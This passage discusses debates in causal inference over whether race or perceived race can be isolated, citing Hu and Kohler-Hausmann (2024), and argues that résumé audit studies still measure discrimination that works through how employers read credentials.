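In later work, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) discuss what they call the predominant view in causal inference, that the effect of race is the effect of perceiving it. Mossé and colleagues cite evidence, summarised by Hu, that even a name can change how people interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience. If so, perceived race is no easier to isolate than race itself. Hu still holds that race explains worse treatment in a way that causal models cannot represent.

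This evidence counts against the claim that a résumé audit changes only race in the employer's mind, but it is a poor reason to discard the audit. If an employer thinks less of a degree after reading the name Jamal, that is one way racial discrimination works, and the gap in callbacks includes its effect.
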